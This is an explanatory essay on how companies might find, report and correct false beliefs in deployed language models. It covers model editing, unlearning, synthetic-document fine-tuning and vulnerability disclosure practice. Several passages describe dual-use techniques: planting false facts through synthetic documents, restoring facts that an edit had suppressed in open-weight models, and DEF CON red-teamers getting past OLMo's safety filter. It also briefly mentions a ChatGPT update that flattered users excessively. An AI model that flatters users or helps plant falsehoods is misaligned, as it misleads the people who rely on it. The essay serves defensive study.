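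In the reverse experiment, which matters more for a recall, the researchers edited a model with sentences of the form "X is not English". Afterwards, the model often answered "English" to the plain question, 81.5% of the time with MEMIT on the first set. A company that tried to insert "Bixonimania is not a real disease" might therefore strengthen the link between bixonimania and disease. Inserting a positive statement, such as "Bixonimania is a hoax", would probably be safer.

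Liu, Xu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge whether the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT produced the new answer 93.4% of the time on the first set, but correctly judged the statement containing that answer only 37.3% of the time. People often ask a chatbot to check something they have read, so a correction that fails in this format would not reach many of the people who need it.

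One possible explanation is that the old fact is still in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried to recover original facts after ROME and MEMIT edits. They trained a mask, which switches off selected weights in an edited layer, on 3,000 edits and then applied it to 1,700 others. The models preferred the original answer again in 68 to 82% of these 1,700 cases, though the mask switched off only about 5 to 15% of the layer's weights.

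The mask could not have stored the original answers to facts that were not used to create it, so those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal. In later layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, picks up this signal and overrides the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 0.045 before a ROME edit to 0.87 after it, far higher than for a fact the model had learned in training. Keeping the mask in place during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%.

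These experiments replaced truths with falsehoods, so an isolated error may be easier to remove than they suggest. But if an edit only suppresses a false belief, the falsehood could return after further training. With an open-weight model, someone could also bring it back on purpose.

A correction should also change the answers that follow from it. If a model learns that Keir Starmer has become the British prime minister, it should be able to say what year the prime minister was born. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) tested such questions on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The table covers only questions whose answers did not appear in the inserted sentence.

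| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.2% |
| MEMIT | 12.7% |
| Further training on the sentence, all weights | 7.8% |
| PropMEND | 22.4% |
| The sentence placed in the prompt | 22.4% |

When the answer did appear in the sentence, further training raised the score from 11.6% to 76.0%, so the model had learned the sentence but could not reason from it. PropMEND trains a second network to adjust each edit so that the model can also answer questions about what the edited fact implies. This matched the result from prompting, which requires no change to the weights.

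The low scores are partly due to the model's size. A model that hasn't learned when Starmer was born can't answer the question, however well the edit works. A second test therefore used facts about well-known countries, people and other subjects. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the subjects and relations resembled those in its training, but 17.7% when both were new. A company could train such a network on the kinds of consequences it expects, but would have less reason to trust the network on consequences the company hasn't thought of.

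### Evidence that editing can work

The collapse after many edits seems to be avoidable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied newer methods that keep working over long series of edits and found that they all subtract a running average of past gradients from each new gradient and rescale what remains. Each edit starts from a gradient, which indicates how a layer's output should change. Gradients from different edits have a common part, and if every edit includes it, the changes build up in one direction. Subtracting the average and rescaling makes separate edits interfere less. Early edits make the average more accurate, which helps later edits work better.

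Ma and colleagues built an improved version, StableEdit. After 20,000 edits with it, Mistral 7B scored 87.4% on the edited questions from one standard set and 82.9% on rewordings, but it scored zero when edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. After 500,000 StableEdit edits from another set, three models still scored 71 to 75% on the edited questions. Each edit took about a tenth of a second, and Llama 3's results on five general language tasks stayed close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

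Some of these gains may have little to do with knowledge. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the unedited Llama 3 scored 0.02% on the questions chosen for editing and 0.26% on those meant to stay unchanged. Guessing should score higher than that, so the model was probably answering in a form that the scoring did not accept. After StableEdit, the scores were 97.9% and 69.2%. The edits apparently taught the model the expected form of answer as well as the answers themselves. The study shows that a model can still work after thousands of edits, but not whether the edits would pass the tests with negation or hidden facts.

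Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a real recall in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. They tried to stop three open language models, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, from recommending software packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code, and programmers often ask models which ones to install. Models sometimes invent a package name, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it.

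The researchers first looked for errors that a model repeats. They gave a model each request five times, checked the recommended package names against PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and kept requests where more than half of the answers contained an invented name. This left between 609 and 1,134 requests per model. They used 50 at a time for editing, repeated this with four different sets of 50, and held out the rest for testing.

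The BOUND method finds the five weight matrices that most affect a model's preference for invented package names over real ones. It then adds a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to each matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training raises the probability of real packages, lowers that of invented ones and penalises changes to other predictions. This is closer to a very selective form of fine-tuning than to ROME's single calculation. Finding the matrices and training the adapters took under two minutes on average and produced a 731-kilobyte file. A company could remove the file if it caused side effects.

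On the requests used for editing, the share of recommended packages that did not exist fell from 44.6% to 9.0%. On held-out requests, it fell from 44.2% to 15.3%, so the models had learned more than a list of names to avoid. But 31% of answers to the held-out requests still contained at least one invented package, down from 86%. The researchers chose requests that were especially likely to cause the error, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower both before and after the edit.

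The benefit shrank when the task changed. The share of invented packages fell by 34.0% when the models wrote installation commands, but by only 12.8% when they wrote whole programs. Side effects on general programming ability were small. On a standard coding test, the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The study also shows how an edit can appear to succeed by making a model useless. After ROME, the share of Llama 3.1's answers with an invented package fell from 83% to 16% on the requests used for editing. But only 1% of its answers contained a real package, because it had largely stopped recommending packages. With BOUND, a little over 80% of answers to held-out requests contained at least one real package, about the same as before the edit. A real package is one that exists, though it may still be the wrong one for the job.

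### Has a company edited a released model?

No company in the known cases reported such an edit, so those cases include no before-and-after test. The experiments described here used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, none of which was a live product. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effectiveness of editing in real applications "remains unexplored".

The company would also have to calculate and test a separate edit for every version it still offers, because keys, values and weights differ between models and an edit made for one snapshot cannot simply be copied to another. A successor trained from scratch would not include the edit either.

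### Tests for an edit

The company should write its held-out tests before making the edit. For bixonimania, they could look like this:

| Test | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | "What is bixonimania?", with no limit on length | A correct opening followed by repetition or the old claim |
| Rewordings | "Can screens give you bixonimania?" | An edit tied to one phrasing |
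| Negation and fact-checking | "True or false: bixonimania is a recognised disease" | A link between words that ignores the rest of the sentence |
| Consequences | "Which doctor should I see about bixonimania?" | A corrected definition that does not affect advice |
| Tasks that never name the claim | "My eyelids are sore and pink after work. What could it be?" | The false belief still shaping a diagnosis |
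| Neighbouring facts | "What causes blepharitis?" | Doubt about real diseases |
| Usefulness | The share of answers about sore eyelids that name a plausible real condition | Vague answers or refusals that only look like a correction |
| Challenge | "My doctor told me I have bixonimania" | A correction that the model abandons under pressure |
| Later training | All of these questions after the next round of fine-tuning | A suppressed belief that comes back |

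The company should run these tests on the unedited model too, both times with web search off and without any corrective prompt.

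## Can further training remove the belief?

If an edit fails, the company can roll back to an older version of the model, fine-tune the current one on correct answers, fine-tune it on synthetic documents, apply unlearning, or train a new model on filtered data. These options are listed in rough order of cost.

### Going back to an older version

A rollback takes only hours because the older weights already exist, and the company just sends users' questions to them again. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter people excessively.

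Rolling back to an older version can't help if that version held the belief too. The company can check beforehand by testing every version it has kept on its held-out questions. For "vegetative electron microscopy", it might have to go back many versions, since the phrase persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. A rollback is most likely to work when the falsehood first appeared in the latest update.

Returning to the older version also brings back that version's errors. If its training text ends a year earlier, its facts are a year further out of date, and it lacks any safety fixes made since. Customers who chose the faulty snapshot will stay on it unless the company retires it.

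Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a round of fine-tuning introduced the belief, the company can return to the checkpoint before that round and repeat the round without the suspect data. This avoids repeating the expensive pre-training, so it should take days or weeks instead of months.

### Fine-tuning on correct answers

The simplest kind of further training uses questions paired with correct answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The computation may take only hours, but writing and checking the examples takes longer.

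A model retrained on the correct answers may learn little more than those answers. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on the true capitals of countries, the models stated the capitals correctly but still made wrong decisions. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar limit when training a model to trust facts in its prompt. Adding short question-and-answer examples did not make the model use the facts more in other tasks. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in the examples.

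A company correcting a model's belief in bixonimania should therefore train it on examples that use the correct fact, such as advice to someone with sore eyelids or a letter from a clinic. It should also include examples about real eyelid diseases, or the model may learn to call any unfamiliar disease a hoax.

### Why a published correction may not be enough

A company could also hope that training a model on text that includes the correction will remove the false belief. Retracted scientific articles are a good test of this, because journals have publicly withdrawn them. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 such articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and the models' training data ended at least nine months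 after the last retraction.

Without web access, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B denied the retraction in 82% of cases, Google's Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88%. Even when the models recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. The journal's notice instead says that the paper misdescribed where its materials came from and how the researchers made their measurements.

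The models had learned something about retractions, though. All three gave the same answer for 139 of the 161 articles, whereas independent answers would have matched for about 99. Given titles and abstracts from eight ordinary journals, they also called sound articles retracted only 28 times in nearly 49,000 answers.

The models may have issued some of the denials because they took the question to be whether the abstract mentioned a retraction. They often replied that the text provided did not mention one. A different prompt might have brought out more of what they had learned. But someone who asks about a scientific finding is unlikely to mention retractions, and an earlier study by Thelwall and others found that ChatGPT never brought them up.

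Thelwall suggests that the models may have forgotten the retractions, or stored them in a way that titles and abstracts do not prompt the models to recall. The form of the correction may also matter, because a retraction notice typically names the article and gives a reason but need not repeat the finding. A model could therefore learn that an article was retracted without connecting the retraction to the finding, which may have appeared many times in its training data in news stories and later papers.

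Earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues suggests that when claims in their training text conflict, models adopt the one that appears more often or whose source looks more trustworthy. Both tendencies would favour a widely cited article over a brief notice. The evidence on trustworthiness is mixed. The institutions named in Slocum and colleagues' own documents made no difference, but the essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites other experiments in which models learned to recognise a document's quality and weighted its contents accordingly.

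If frequency matters most, one correction on the company's website will do little. The company would have to supply many texts that state the truth and connect it to the subjects people ask about.

### Teaching the truth with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning can produce those texts. Slocum and colleagues used it to plant falsehoods, but a company could use the same steps to teach a truth:

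1. **Describe the facts.** Someone writes several paragraphs of background, evidence and consequences. For bixonimania, this would cover who invented it and why, what happened to the papers, and what really causes sore eyelids. The detail matters because a bare claim leaves related questions open.
2. **Plan the documents.** A language model lists kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then thinks of specific ones. Sutradhar and Roger used 18 kinds per fact and varied the style, the length and whether the text stated the fact or took it for granted.
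3. **Write and revise them.** The model drafts each document, criticises it and rewrites it.
4. **Add ordinary text.** Besides mixing in web pages, Slocum and colleagues put a short marker before each synthetic document, also to keep the planted fact out of unrelated conversations.
5. **Train the model** to predict the documents word by word, as in pre-training.

Sutradhar and Roger's editing step also removed from the documents any hint of the fact they were meant to replace. A correction can't always do this. Bixonimania, for example, is a hoax, so documents written to correct a belief in it have to mention the false claim in order to deny it.

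Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents came to about 20 million tokens. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report good results at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with about 9,600 longer documents totalling roughly the same number of tokens. In several of their experiments, training on a smaller set three times worked best.

They also found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data, because the model that wrote the documents kept using it for invented people. They reduced this repetition by listing names and phrases to avoid and by supplying random names. The repeated name did little harm in research on planted falsehoods, but after a correction the model could come to believe that an invented Dr Chen, study or quotation is real. A company would therefore also need to check the documents' details against real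 sources.

Models also often answered direct questions about a planted fact correctly but did not use the fact in tasks. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by leaving out the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages, and by writing documents closer to the task. A company can't take these changes too far, because the correction should come up when someone describes sore eyelids but not when they ask for a recipe.

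### Side effects of the documents

Training a finished chatbot on documents can damage its ability to chat. Højmark and Scheurer found that some models sometimes failed to stop after a good answer and went on to produce random words or something that looked like a web page. This happened in 2 to 10% of answers from GPT OSS 120B but almost never with Kimi K2.5. In reply to a question about their post, they also tested some of their models on general knowledge and following instructions, and performance had dropped.

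The order of training may matter. Another researcher, replying to the same post, trained Nemotron 3 120B on the synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. That model used the planted facts and was as capable as a version that had never seen the documents. A developer that still has a checkpoint from before chat training could do the same, but would have to repeat all the later training and testing.

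Ordinary tests can miss more specific damage. Nutter and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure whether a model can still tell real things from made-up ones. The tester asks whether something is real or fictional, starts the answer with "It is", and looks at the probabilities of the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Sutradhar and Roger applied this test to 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. For newly invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari, the average p rose from 0.008 in the original model to 0.343 after training. For famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, it rose only from 0.002 to 0.063, and for real things it stayed at about 0.95 or higher. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

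The trained models had therefore become more likely to accept invented things as real, though they had not begun to doubt real ones. This side effect would be especially bad when correcting a belief in bixonimania, because the model might reject that fake disease and then accept the next one.

Documents that teach a truth may not have this effect. The experiment's documents confidently described false things, often ones that did not exist. Documents about a hoax might instead make a model too suspicious. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility, so the company should ask the model about invented and real diseases before and after training.

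The damage also seems selective. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic documents and used probes to track its beliefs. Beliefs chosen as controls stayed largely stable compared with the others.

### Training the model to forget

Unlearning makes the false answers less probable, without necessarily teaching the model anything else. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a test of whether unlearning removes a claim or only particular answers.

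The most relevant part of Paul and colleagues' study uses 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. All the papers were in Dolma, a public collection of text used to train OLMo models. For each claim, GPT-5 wrote up to eight questions: multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank, and questions about whether a reason explains an assertion. The researchers kept the questions that OLMo 3 7B already answered in line with the retracted paper and divided them into two sets covering the same claims. They trained the model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. If the training removed the claims themselves, scores on both sets should fall.

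They tried several methods. The simplest, gradient difference, updates the weights θ like this:

θ′ = θ − η wᵣ ∇Lᵣ + η w_f ∇L_f

Lᵣ is higher when the model assigns less probability to answers it should keep, and L_f is the same measure for answers it should forget. Subtracting the gradient of Lᵣ makes the answers to keep more probable, and adding the gradient of L_f makes the answers to forget less probable. wᵣ and w_f set how much each gradient counts, and η sets the step size.

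Nothing in the formula says when an answer is improbable enough. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake by comparing the answer's current probability *p* with its original probability p₀:

L = −(2/β) log σ(β log(p₀/p))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the push against an answer weakens as the answer becomes less probable. Paul and colleagues set β to 0.3. At that setting, the push starts at full strength, falls to 40% once the answer has become 100 times less probable, and falls to 3% once it has become a million times less probable. One version of NPO also trains the model on answers it should keep.

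The table shows the percentage of exact matches before and after unlearning. In the first two columns of scores, a high score means the model still repeats the retracted claims, so a fall is good. In the last two, a fall means unlearning has damaged the model.

| Model and method | Questions used for training | Other questions about the same claims | Claims from papers cited by the retracted ones | General knowledge |
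|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, trained on set 1 | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference, trained on set 2 | 85 → 44 | 88 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 59 → 56 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference, trained on set 1 | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with answers to keep, trained on set 1 | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with answers to keep, trained on set 2 | 76 → 2 | 85 → 44 | 84 → 81 | 65 → 56 |

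The first row shows most clearly how a failed correction can look successful. OLMo's score fell by almost half on the trained questions but by only 7 points on the others. Training had penalised specific answers to those questions, while also rewarding the model for keeping what it had learned from closely related papers. The easiest way to do both was probably to change its answers to the trained questions and keep its belief in the claim. A company that tested only those questions would have badly overestimated the effect.

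On Llama, the effect of NPO did carry over to the other questions, where the score fell from 76% to 13%. But the general knowledge score also fell, from 65% to 51%, and the model lost many claims from the cited papers, which the training wasn't meant to remove. Its score on a school science test barely changed, but a company could hardly release a model with that much damage elsewhere to correct one falsehood.

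The 13% is also suspiciously low. A model that had forgotten the claims would guess, and guessing gets right about half of the true-or-false questions and a quarter of the four-option ones. Llama may have learned to avoid the expected answers, or to reply in a form that exact matching marks as wrong.

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular answers, but their results are more varied. Training OLMo on the second set of questions reduced its score on the first from 88% to 55%, though a more lenient score based on shared words fell only from 95% to 83%. Training Llama on the second set with NPO reduced its score on the first from 85% to 44%, with much less damage to the cited claims. Forgetting can therefore spread to other questions, but how far it spreads and how much damage the training does depend on the model, the method and the choice of questions.

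The models unlearned answers to true-or-false questions and questions about reasons more easily than answers to multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Training on more rewordings made them forget more thoroughly, but claims deeply rooted in the training text were harder to remove. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Creating the test dataset cost only about $37 in calls to GPT-5.

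Removing a false belief also doesn't control what the model will say instead. In one computer science question, the original answer was that an effect was "substantial". After unlearning, OLMo answered "near-zero" with all five methods. This may also be false, because a retraction often means that the evidence is unreliable, not that the opposite is true. For most false beliefs, a company would do better to teach the right answer than to only remove the wrong one.

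### Filtering the data and training again

The most thorough option is to remove the falsehood from the training text and train a new model, which takes weeks or months. Few false claims could justify that on their own, so a company would instead filter the falsehood out of the data for its next planned model.

As with "vegetative electron microscopy", deleting every page that contains "bixonimania" would also remove the articles that expose the error. A model trained without any of these pages would be unprepared if it later found the fake papers through web search. Removing only the pages that present the disease as real makes more sense, but a word search can't pick those out.

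Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with small models suggests that even careful filtering may leave enough clues for the model to work out the claim. An isolated invention such as bixonimania should be easier to filter out than a popular misconception that many pages imply without stating.

Developers could also add synthetic documents that teach the truth to the new model's pre-training text. The model would learn to chat afterwards, which should avoid the problems of training a finished chatbot on documents.

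### When the belief comes back

Companies keep training their models after release, and some let customers fine-tune them too. This further training can accidentally undo unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data. In the study's own tests, later training weakened the unlearning even though the training text did not contain the forgotten answers. The effect was stronger when the text overlapped more with the material used for unlearning.

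The form of the new text may matter more than its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten answers came back after training on questions in the same format about other people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format. So if a company made a model unlearn its answers to "What is bixonimania?", later training on "What is blepharitis?" might bring them back. Rewording the examples used for unlearning can reduce this risk.

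One explanation is that unlearning moves the weights a short way, and later training moves them back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) measured this in neural networks that had learned logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost exactly in the direction that reversed the erasure.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that in image-recognition models, further training on permitted data restored forgotten material after most unlearning methods, but not in models retrained without that material. For a fair comparison, the study recommends giving the unlearned model and a retrained one the same later training. The retrained model never learned the claim, so it has nothing to recover. If the claim returns only in the unlearned model, the unlearning did not remove it.

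Retraining a large model just for that comparison is too expensive. Before release, a company could instead fine-tune a copy of the corrected model on ordinary conversations to see whether the falsehood returns.

These experiments mostly removed knowledge without replacing it. A correction that teaches the truth might last longer, because later training text may support it. Nobody seems to have tested this for a false belief that arose naturally.

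### Passing the belief to the next model

Even a new model trained from scratch, without the old one's weights, can learn the same falsehood from the same web pages. It can also learn it from the old model's answers if developers reuse them as training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. People also publish chatbots' answers online, and these can end up in the next collection of web text.

Fiction from the company's own research can also reach a model this way. Anthropic found that an early version of a Claude 4 model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional company from one of its alignment experiments. A company that publishes synthetic documents should therefore give them labels that its own data filters can detect.

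Correcting the old model before it writes any more training data would reduce the risk. Even adding the correct fact to its system prompt could help, because the new model can learn from the corrected answers without ever seeing that prompt. The company would still have to check the answers. If even a small fraction of them repeated the false belief, a large dataset could contain thousands of false statements.

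A search for the claim's usual wording will miss some training examples that carry the belief, such as a made-up patient record whose diagnosis follows from the belief without naming it. The company should therefore also test the new model on the original held-out questions before release.

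## What does software vulnerability disclosure offer?

Outsiders found every false claim in the known cases, and some of their complaints reached the companies through journalists, a privacy organisation or a senator's letter. People who find security flaws in software have a more orderly process called coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the public learns the details afterwards. The practice has developed over about three decades, and much of it would also work for false beliefs. The secrecy is harder to transfer because it is meant to protect people from attackers, and a false belief misleads people even when there is no attacker.

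### From private report to public advisory

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps finders and companies deal with security flaws. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into phases, from discovery to the installation of the fix. Cybersecurity agencies in four countries give detailed advice on most of them in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The usual sequence is:

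1. **Private report.** The finder sends the company a summary of the flaw, ideally with a minimal demonstration and an assessment of the impact. The company should reply within a set time, such as two to three business days. It should also keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.
2. **Triage.** Staff check that the flaw is real, judge how dangerous it is and decide how urgently to fix it.
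3. **Fix.** The company develops a patch or a temporary workaround and lets the finder check it. It also looks for other flaws of the same kind.
4. **Deadline.** The finder and the company settle when the details will become public. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.
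5. **Public advisory.** The company describes the flaw, its severity and what customers should do, on a page that anyone can read. An identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and a list of affected versions tells customers whether they have it.
6. **Deployment.** Customers install the fix.

### Where to report a false answer

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 96 had no public way to report flaws. Only seven policies took a position on hallucinations, and six of those excluded them. Amazon explained that such problems may be "about responsible AI usage", with "no clear application security impact".

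Companies have other reasons for rejecting reports about AI. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which wouldn't rule out a systematic false belief, since by definition it recurs. OpenAI excludes some problems that "cannot be fixed directly". This is a stronger reason, because changing one fact in the weights is unreliable, but a company can often correct the answer with a prompt or a source. A programme that pays for security flaws can reasonably exclude false answers, as long as people can report them somewhere else.

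In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and the operators of incident databases. They recorded what each system accepts but did not submit a plain factual error to any of them, so the last column of this table is inferred from each system's scope. A hazard here means a set of conditions that may lead to harm.

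| Reporting system | What it accepts | Would it take a plain factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form, Google's AI reward programme, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities in the company's own systems | Probably not |
| OpenAI's Report Content form | Safety incidents involving its own systems | Possibly, if the answer breaks a content policy |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Probably not |
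| CISA | Security incidents in any system | Probably not |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | All incidents | Most likely if someone planted the falsehood |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for AI flaws | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents already reported elsewhere | Possibly |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Probably, if the error could cause harm |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public collections | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | Probably, especially after harm or press coverage |
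| The OECD's reporting framework | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | In principle, but it has no public form yet |

The public databases are the most likely to accept a report of a false belief, but they can't change the model. The companies that can change it have reporting forms mostly for security flaws.

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, accepts reports of any kind of flaw. It has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and databases. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team used their comments to improve the form. No one has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

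Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version gave the answer, how the person accessed it, and where the person was, because laws differ between countries. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

These details matter because the same model can give different answers in different products. People can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through the API or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Suppose someone reports only that "Claude" recommended the closed eating-disorder helpline. An employee who checks this in Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt contains the correction, will probably see the new helpline and may close the report, while a support app built on the API keeps giving the old one.

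A report of a false belief should also include the full conversation, the date and whether web search was on. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier that lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. The form has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society. Researchers had pointed out during the consultation that subtle misinformation may look minor in one conversation but be severe at scale.

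### How much evidence is enough?

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the August 2024 DEF CON conference in Las Vegas, where hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. A panel that included people responsible for OLMo's safety judged whether each reported problem was significant, supported by the evidence, and contrary to the model's published documentation.

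Most reports failed the first round of review. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure, when the panel wanted evidence of a general flaw. In ordinary software, one successful break-in proves that a vulnerability exists. A language model's answers are partly random and nobody expects all of them to be right, so one bad answer may only reflect an error rate the developer already knows about, or may be the one failure among hundreds of attempts.

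To show a general flaw, participants had to submit a set of prompts and the model's outputs and argue that together they contradicted the documentation. The event's software recorded every prompt and output, so nobody could hide attempts in which the model had behaved well.

One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safety filter, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then set payments of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. After the first day, it stopped paying for single-prompt attacks on the filter because participants could produce so many of them. The engineer then gathered broader evidence and earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

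A similar standard would suit false beliefs. A reporter could ask the chatbot a question in ten different wordings, trying each in four new conversations, then state how many of the 40 answers contained the falsehood and attach all of them. But that is a lot to ask of someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had just read a false claim that he had murdered his children. The company can repeat the question far more easily, so it should accept a single false answer as a lead and do the counting itself. McGregor and colleagues likewise recommend giving single examples some recognition, within limits.

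The developer's documentation is a bigger obstacle. The panel could call something a flaw only if it contradicted what the developer had said the model was for. ChatGPT comes with a notice that it can make mistakes, so a false answer doesn't contradict its documentation. A company that wants useful reports could publish a threshold, for example that it will investigate any harmful falsehood that appears in more than a tenth of new conversations.

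The exercise also showed how a developer can resolve a report without changing the model. OLMo's documentation described the model as supporting all common uses. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up, and the panel changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this change to prevent harm among responsible users, but they did not measure its effect. Anyone who doesn't read the documentation could still get the same bad advice.

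Most participants tried to get past the safety filter, so the exercise gives little evidence about how well a panel would handle factual errors, which may need more specialised judges. Elsevier at first defended "vegetative electron microscopy", which shows that even a journal editor can accept a false term as correct.

### A plan for changing released models

Once the company has confirmed a report, someone has to decide what to change. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed an early plan for this in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They adapted it from the way security teams respond to incidents and intended it for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up.

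It lists five kinds of restriction. A company can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its capabilities, forbid certain uses or shut it down. Blocking users makes sense against misuse, but people who receive a false answer have usually just asked an ordinary question. Limiting use reduces false answers only by reducing useful ones too. An output filter, or a ban on medical uses while the company repairs a medical falsehood, would suit a false belief better. None of the five covers the quickest remedies, which add to the model's prompt instead of restricting the model.

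O'Brien and colleagues' advice on organisation is more useful here. They recommend that a company decide in advance what will trigger a correction and who may order it. Its contracts should let it change or withdraw a model, and customers whose services affect people's safety should have a fallback ready. When something goes wrong, the company should contact those customers first, test the repaired model before restoring service, and find out why earlier tests missed the problem. If the model had a false belief about a disease, the company would first contact developers of health apps.

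CISA's advice on fixing software would fill some gaps. A company that finds one invented disease in a model should look for others from the same source. The person who reported the falsehood knows which questions produced it, so the company should also let them try the corrected model. If the staff who receive the report withhold some of those questions from the team making the fix, they can use them to test it.

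Companies can withdraw a model quickly when little depends on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because of hallucinations. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once many products rely on it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available through the API, which fits that concern.

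The plan has since become part of broader security proposals. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the same corrections and adds that they depend on set thresholds and continuous monitoring. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency listed a new guide to incident response in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". Its title refers to training and evaluation, which normally come before release. Companies have used some of the plan's measures, as when OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, but there is no sign that they were following the plan. The plan is also voluntary, unlike a regulator's order to recall a product.

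### When secrecy does harm

Keeping a security flaw secret gives the company time to fix it before attackers learn how to use it. But an ordinary false belief can mislead people without an attacker. A chatbot can tell someone with sore eyelids that they have bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist, whether or not anyone has published the error. A warning would give that person a reason to check the answer. If 1,000 people a day receive the falsehood, keeping it secret for 90 days means 90,000 people receive it without a warning. For most false beliefs, the company should therefore warn people as soon as it has confirmed the problem, even if it has no fix yet.

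Some falsehoods are useful to attackers, though. If a coding model keeps recommending an invented software package, criminals could register the package's name once the company publishes it. The company should ask the operators of the package collection to reserve the name before publishing it. If someone has already registered the name and is using it to spread malicious code, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and programmers need to know the name at once.

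A planted falsehood raises a similar problem. Someone might publish fake pages so that chatbots give out a fraudulent telephone number for a bank. Customers need to know immediately that the number is false, but a full account of which websites the attacker used, and how the pages got into training data or search results, would help others do the same with another bank. McGregor and colleagues note more generally that disclosure informs users but can also guide bad actors to flaws that have not yet been fixed.

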